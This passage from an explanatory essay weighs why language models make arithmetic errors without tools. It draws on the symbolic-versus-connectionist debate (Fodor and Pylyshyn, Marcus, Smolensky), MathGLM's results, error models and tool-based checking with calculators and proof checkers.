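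Tzamos objects that the ability still lies outside the model, just as building aeroplanes hasn't made people able to fly. Tzamos also argues that a system that can't compute can't fully understand computation, but offers no evidence that a model reasons better when it does the calculating itself. Sah's results give little support to this idea, since the circuits raised accuracy on 1,319 school word problems by about one percentage point in each model. This is a weak test, though, because the circuits ignore sums with dollar signs, decimals or more than two numbers, which are common in such problems.

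The more practical worry is that a model without a sense of size won't notice a bad result. If it drops a digit and writes `print(478 + 35)`, the tool correctly adds those numbers and returns 513. A person who expected about 800 would look again. Models do have some sense of size. Claude 3.5 Haiku has a path that estimates a sum's approximate size, and Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by about 1 percent on average. None of the experiments described here tests whether a model uses such estimates to check a tool's results.

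Even a good sense of how large an answer should be would catch only some mistakes. If the model swaps two digits in 478 + 356 and enters 487 + 356, the calculator returns 843, which looks as plausible as the correct answer, 834. Or suppose a coat costs £40 after a 20 percent discount and the user asks for the original price. The correct calculation is 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, but a model that enters 40 × 1.2 gets 48, which also looks plausible.

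Software can do some of the checking instead. *Sketchpad* includes a program for solving equations, which substitutes each rational solution back into the equation before it returns the answer. In a test with 200 planted wrong solutions, the checks rejected them all. In 200 other runs, each with one corrupted intermediate result, the checks rejected 185, and the answer was still right in the remaining 15. This is far more reliable than a rough estimate, but it only tests the solution against the equation the program received, so a wrong answer passes if the model has turned the user's question into the wrong equation.

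## What do researchers conclude about learned and programmed computation?

Researchers hold four main views on why a network that has read countless sums can't add reliably without a calculator. Some think that networks lack rules that hold for any number. Others blame the way developers train general models. A third group thinks that models follow a sound method but make occasional errors. A few doubt that it is fair to expect exactness from a system built to interpret ambiguous text. The debate about rules began decades before today's language models.

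### Rules for any number

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that thinking works on symbols, which people combine by rule, much as a program works on variables. They opposed connectionism, the view that the mind works like a network of simple units, which learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. Part of their evidence is that mental abilities come in groups, a property they call systematicity. Someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Likewise, a pupil who can add 478 and 356 can add 874 and 653. A rule explains this because it applies in the same way to any symbols. A network that has only associated particular inputs with particular answers might have one ability without the other.

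Nobody in this debate denied that a network can carry out rules, since simple threshold units are enough to build a general-purpose computer. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that when a network does this, the rules explain the thinking and the units are only the hardware. The transformer that Percepta built to run compiled programs is a network of this kind.

In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of the 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, the psychologist Gary Marcus asks what a learner does with inputs unlike any it has seen. In one case, the learner sees 1010 paired with 1010, 0100 with 0100, 1110 with 1110 and 0000 with 0000, and must then give the output for 1111. Nearly everyone answers 1111, because the output seems to copy the input. But every example ends in 0, so 1110 fits them equally well, and some networks give that answer.

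This happens because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the input that the weight multiplies. The last digit is 0 in every training example, so the weights that multiply it never change, and the network can't learn that a 1 there should produce a 1. Numbers longer than any in training cause the same difficulty, which is why McLeish and colleagues started their column labels at random points.

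People seem to find such patterns very early. In experiments by Marcus and colleagues, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to "sentences" with one pattern, such as *ga na ga* and *li ti li*. Afterwards they paid more attention to sentences with a different pattern, such as *wo fe fe*, than to sentences with the familiar one, such as *wo fe wo*. The test syllables were all new, so the infants must have learned something about the pattern itself.

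Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules. With the right weights, a network that spreads each number over many units can copy any input, but other weights would give it a collection of special cases, and nothing guarantees that training will find the rule. GPT-3.5 behaved as if it had special cases, since it usually failed when the answer was longer than both operands, even though the column method works the same way for those sums.

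### Structure without separate symbols

The connectionist Paul Smolensky replied that networks can have structured states without storing separate symbols. In this scheme, each slot in a structure has its own list of numbers, and so does each thing that can fill a slot. The network multiplies the two lists for each pair and adds up the results. To represent 47, let the tens slot be (0.6, 0.8) and the ones slot (0.8, −0.6), and let each digit stand for itself:

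4 × (0.6, 0.8) + 7 × (0.8, −0.6) = (8.0, −1.0)

Neither 8.0 nor −1.0 is a digit of 47, but the network can recover both digits. Combining the pattern with the tens slot gives 8.0 × 0.6 − 1.0 × 0.8 = 4, and with the ones slot, 8.0 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.6 = 7. Reversing the digits to 74 gives a different pattern, (7.4, 3.2).

Smolensky thought connectionists should look for new ways to compute with such patterns instead of rebuilding the symbolic machine. GPT-J's helix may be an example, since the model appears to add two numbers by combining angles, without working out a carry.

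Researchers have since found mechanisms inside trained networks that work more like symbol processing. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes three kinds of attention head that work together when a model continues an abstract pattern. In a pattern like *ga na ga*, the first kind would replace each syllable with its role, the second would work out which role comes next, and the third would turn that role back into a syllable. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), researchers trained networks from scratch on a similar task. More varied training data produced stronger symbolic mechanisms, but the networks' architecture made no difference.

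*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) reports that a transformer learned to keep track of variables and look up their values without built-in symbolic operations. The model used the lists of numbers that pass between its layers as addressable memory.

These findings weaken the case that networks need built-in variables, but a learned variable can still be inexact. If noise raised the first entry in the pattern for 47 from 8.0 to 8.9, the two digits would come out as 4.54 and 7.72, which round to 5 and 8, so 47 would become 58.

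### Marcus on MathGLM

*GPT Can Solve Mathematical Problems Without a Calculator* (2023) presents MathGLM, a transformer with 2 billion weights trained from scratch on 50 million arithmetic records. MathGLM got 93.03 percent of a mixed test right, compared with 18.84 percent for GPT-4. It was nearly perfect at adding and subtracting whole numbers, but got only 89.9 percent of five-digit products and 33 percent of decimal products right. The abstract reports almost 100 percent accuracy, but on the mixed test only a looser score, which accepts any answer within 1 percent of the correct one, came that close, at 99.71 percent.

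Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, replied that the MathGLM paper shows nearly the opposite of what its title claims. The model's accuracy fell from 85 percent for five-digit numbers to 41 percent for 12-digit ones. Marcus concluded that MathGLM generalises by similarity, doing best on problems close to its training examples, and never learns the multiplication algorithm. A calculator would score 100 percent at every length because its makers programmed the algorithm into it.

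Marcus took these figures for multiplication, but the test mixed several operations. The comparison with a calculator holds either way. The larger problem is that falling accuracy doesn't reveal which method a model uses. Suppose MathGLM did use long multiplication but got each partial product wrong 0.64 percent of the time. A product of two *n*-digit numbers has *n*² partial products, so its accuracy would be

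accuracy = 0.9936^(*n*²)

| Digits | MathGLM | Long multiplication with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 85% | 85% |
| 6 | 78% | 79% |
| 8 | 68% | 66% |
| 10 | 66% | 53% |
| 12 | 41% | 40% |

The formula matches the five-digit figures because the 0.64 percent rate was chosen to fit them. It also comes close at six, eight and 12 digits, but is 13 points too low at ten. The agreement is partly luck, since the test mixed operations. Still, a correct method with a constant error rate could produce much the same decline that Marcus attributes to similarity.

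The training data make the result harder to interpret. MathGLM's developers added only 50,000 records with numbers of five to 12 digits to the original 50 million. A model would do badly on long numbers if it relied on similarity to its training examples, but also if it had learned a general method mostly from short numbers.

Marcus was right that MathGLM was unreliable, but wrong if he meant "never" to cover all neural networks. The grid controllers described earlier generalized from three-digit sums to 5,000-digit ones after training on records of every step. MathGLM's written steps only split a long expression into single operations. This raised its accuracy from 40.76 to 93.03 percent, but it still had to produce each product all at once.

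### Is general training to blame?

If networks can learn exact addition under the right conditions, general models' arithmetic mistakes may come from how developers train them. People have built accurate ten-digit adders with fewer than 100 weights, both by hand and by training. MathGLM's smallest version, with 10 million weights, got 61.21 percent of the mixed test right, more than three times GPT-4's score. General models have also improved quickly, and GPT-5.5 is almost perfect on the four-digit products that GPT-5.2 mostly got wrong. Bie and colleagues conclude that adding reliably without tools will take new training strategies and data sources, as well as new model designs.

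Training a network on more arithmetic is not enough, however. Shen and colleagues' network learned to multiply five-digit numbers perfectly from 300,000 examples, while MathGLM, trained on 50 million records, still got a tenth of such problems wrong. The smaller network did better because its designers knew how carrying works, and so padded the numbers and reversed the answers. Networks can learn arithmetic, but the most successful ones had help from people who understood the algorithm.

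Specialised training can also harm a model's other abilities. MathGLM's developers noticed this when they trained existing language models on word problems alone. Adding ordinary text to the training data reduced the harm, and accuracy on the word problems fell only from 58.68 to 56.60 percent.

Bie and colleagues expect focused training or tools could fix arithmetic errors, but they doubt developers can make a general system reliable by correcting one weakness at a time. Arithmetic mistakes are easy to find because everyone agrees on the right answer, but a similar weakness in another subject could go unnoticed for much longer.

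### Slips in a sound method

Raju and Netrapalli's noise model supports a more favourable view, in which a language model has the right method but small errors spoil its execution. Linguists similarly distinguish competence, what a speaker knows about a language, from performance, which includes slips of the tongue.

Singh and Strouse found some early evidence that GPT-3.5 uses a method to add numbers. Its accuracy showed no clear trend with the number of carries in a sum. They took its regular mistakes in the fourth digit as a sign of some underlying algorithm, rather than a loose match to similar problems in the training data.

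But an error that nearly always affects the same digit is more like a fault in the method, such as the missing entries in the Pentium's division table, than noise. Bie and colleagues found both kinds of mistake. Close-carry errors looked random and independent, while misalignment errors often depended on how the tokenizer had split the numbers.

The noise view is most convincing when a model writes out its steps, because a reader can then see that the method is correct. It is less convincing when the model answers without showing steps. After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school, but it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a separate calculation of the last digit.

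### Is exactness the wrong demand?

At the end of their paper, Bie and colleagues consider whether language models are the wrong tools for tasks with a single correct answer. There is a good argument that they are. Text rarely specifies exactly what it means. Adding 5 to 9 gives 14 on a shopping list and 2 on a clock, and "3/4" can be a fraction, a date or a time signature. A system that interprets text has to weigh several possible readings, and a network that assigns probabilities does this well. Claude's feature for adding 6 and 9 even helped it guess a journal's year of publication, although the task was not to add numbers.

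Marcus, a critic of language models, partly agrees. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls them efficient at recognising patterns where the results needn't be perfect, but inefficient at reasoning.

However, an ambiguous question can still have an exact answer. Once a model has worked out that a customer wants the total of £478 and £356, only £834 is correct. Bie and colleagues themselves argue that an intelligent system should give much the same answer however the user words the question, as long as the intent is clear. Developers also use models to write proofs, which fail if a single step is wrong. It is reasonable to expect the whole system to be exact, but the network doesn't have to achieve this alone.

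### People with and without paper

People also combine an unreliable memory with reliable procedures. *Memory for Multiplication Facts* (Dallaway, 1992) reports that adults take about a second to answer 7 × 8 and sometimes get such problems wrong, often by giving the answer to a neighbouring one, such as 48 (6 × 8). Dallaway modelled this with a network in which activity spreads from the two digits to possible products. The network's response times and mistakes resembled those of adults, so people may recall the multiplication table more by association than by rule.

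Few people can see the answer to 343 × 822 at a glance. On paper, they start with 3 × 2, write 6, and go on to the next pair of digits. Connectionists argued in the 1980s that people manage to reason logically in this way, because each step is a familiar pattern and the paper stores the results. A scratchpad lets a language model break a problem into familiar steps and store the results, much as paper does for people.

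People made carrying errors in the old navigation tables even though they wrote their work down. They still understood addition, so a wrong carry is weak evidence that a language model doesn't. Models can also be far more accurate than people. Someone who got 1 percent of partial products wrong would multiply two 20-digit numbers correctly only about 2 percent of the time, even if they added perfectly. The leading models in *Sketchpad*'s comparison got every product up to that length right.

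The comparison with people also supports the view that networks lack rules. A pupil who knows the column method can apply it to 30-digit numbers without having practised on numbers that long, and can check a doubtful column. But people don't always generalise so broadly. In an experiment Marcus describes, people pointed at targets with a computer mouse while the researchers secretly altered the feedback at one or two locations. The participants adjusted their aim most at those locations and less and less further away, although a general rule would have applied everywhere.

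So networks resemble people recalling 7 × 8 or adjusting their aim, while programs resemble people following a written method. The comparison that seems fair depends on which ability we mean by "doing arithmetic".

### The price of generality

A program can be exact for inputs of any length, and people can prove it correct, but someone first has to specify what it should do. The column rule is enough for addition, but nobody can write down a comparable rule for deciding whether a photograph shows a cat or whether an email is a complaint. A network can learn such tasks from examples, but its errors are hard to predict. For example, GPT-5 adds 30-digit numbers more accurately than 29-digit ones, and commas eliminate most of GPT-4's mistakes. Neither result can be predicted from the rules of arithmetic.

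Marcus gives a simple illustration of this trade. Take a network with one input unit, which holds a number, and one output unit. It can only compute functions of the form

*f*(*x*) = *mx* + *b*

The examples 3 → 6 and 5 → 10 are enough to fix *m* = 2 and *b* = 0, and the network will then double any number, however large. It generalises perfectly because its design rules out almost all other functions. But it can't learn a phone book, because no straight line connects people's places in the alphabet with their phone numbers. A network with many units for each number can learn the phone book, but the same flexibility lets it learn to double only the numbers it has practised on.

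Developers face this choice when they decide how a model should read numbers. Feeding in a number's value, as xVal does, makes it easy to extend a straight-line relationship, but a language model also has to handle postcodes and flight numbers, whose size means nothing.

### Models write, exact software checks

In many current systems, the network interprets the request and writes a program or a proof, and conventional software runs or checks it. Marcus, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), points to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code includes a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, much of it ordinary if-then rules. Marcus calls such combinations neurosymbolic and thinks they vindicate the argument in *The Algebraic Mind*.

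The leaked code shows that Anthropic finds it useful to put fixed rules around a network, but it doesn't show that a network couldn't learn those rules. Anthropic could have chosen this design for efficiency alone, which is also why mathematicians use calculators. Marcus's definition is also broad, since it includes any chatbot that runs code.

Checking helps most when it is easier than finding the answer. It is hard to see which two numbers multiply to give 8,051, but easy to confirm that 83 × 97 does. A model can therefore guess wrong many times, as long as a program checks each guess by multiplying. Proof checkers such as Lean do the same for mathematical proofs, accepting one only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If one attempt in 100 is correct and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts will include at least one correct proof 99.3 percent of the time, and the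 checker will identify it. Checking is less useful for sums, because it takes about as much work as doing the addition.

GPT-6 Astra's proofs about the grid controllers show how far this division of labour can go. They cover numbers of any length, yet the leading models in *Sketchpad*'s comparison still made mistakes on individual sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. A proof by induction deals with the general step once, while a model working through a 1,000-digit sum repeats it 1,000 times and can make an error each time.

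A proof checker can confirm only the statement it is given. If a model formalises a slightly different theorem from the one its user had in mind, the proof can be correct without answering the user's question. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original question, and no program can do that exactly, because the question is in ordinary language.
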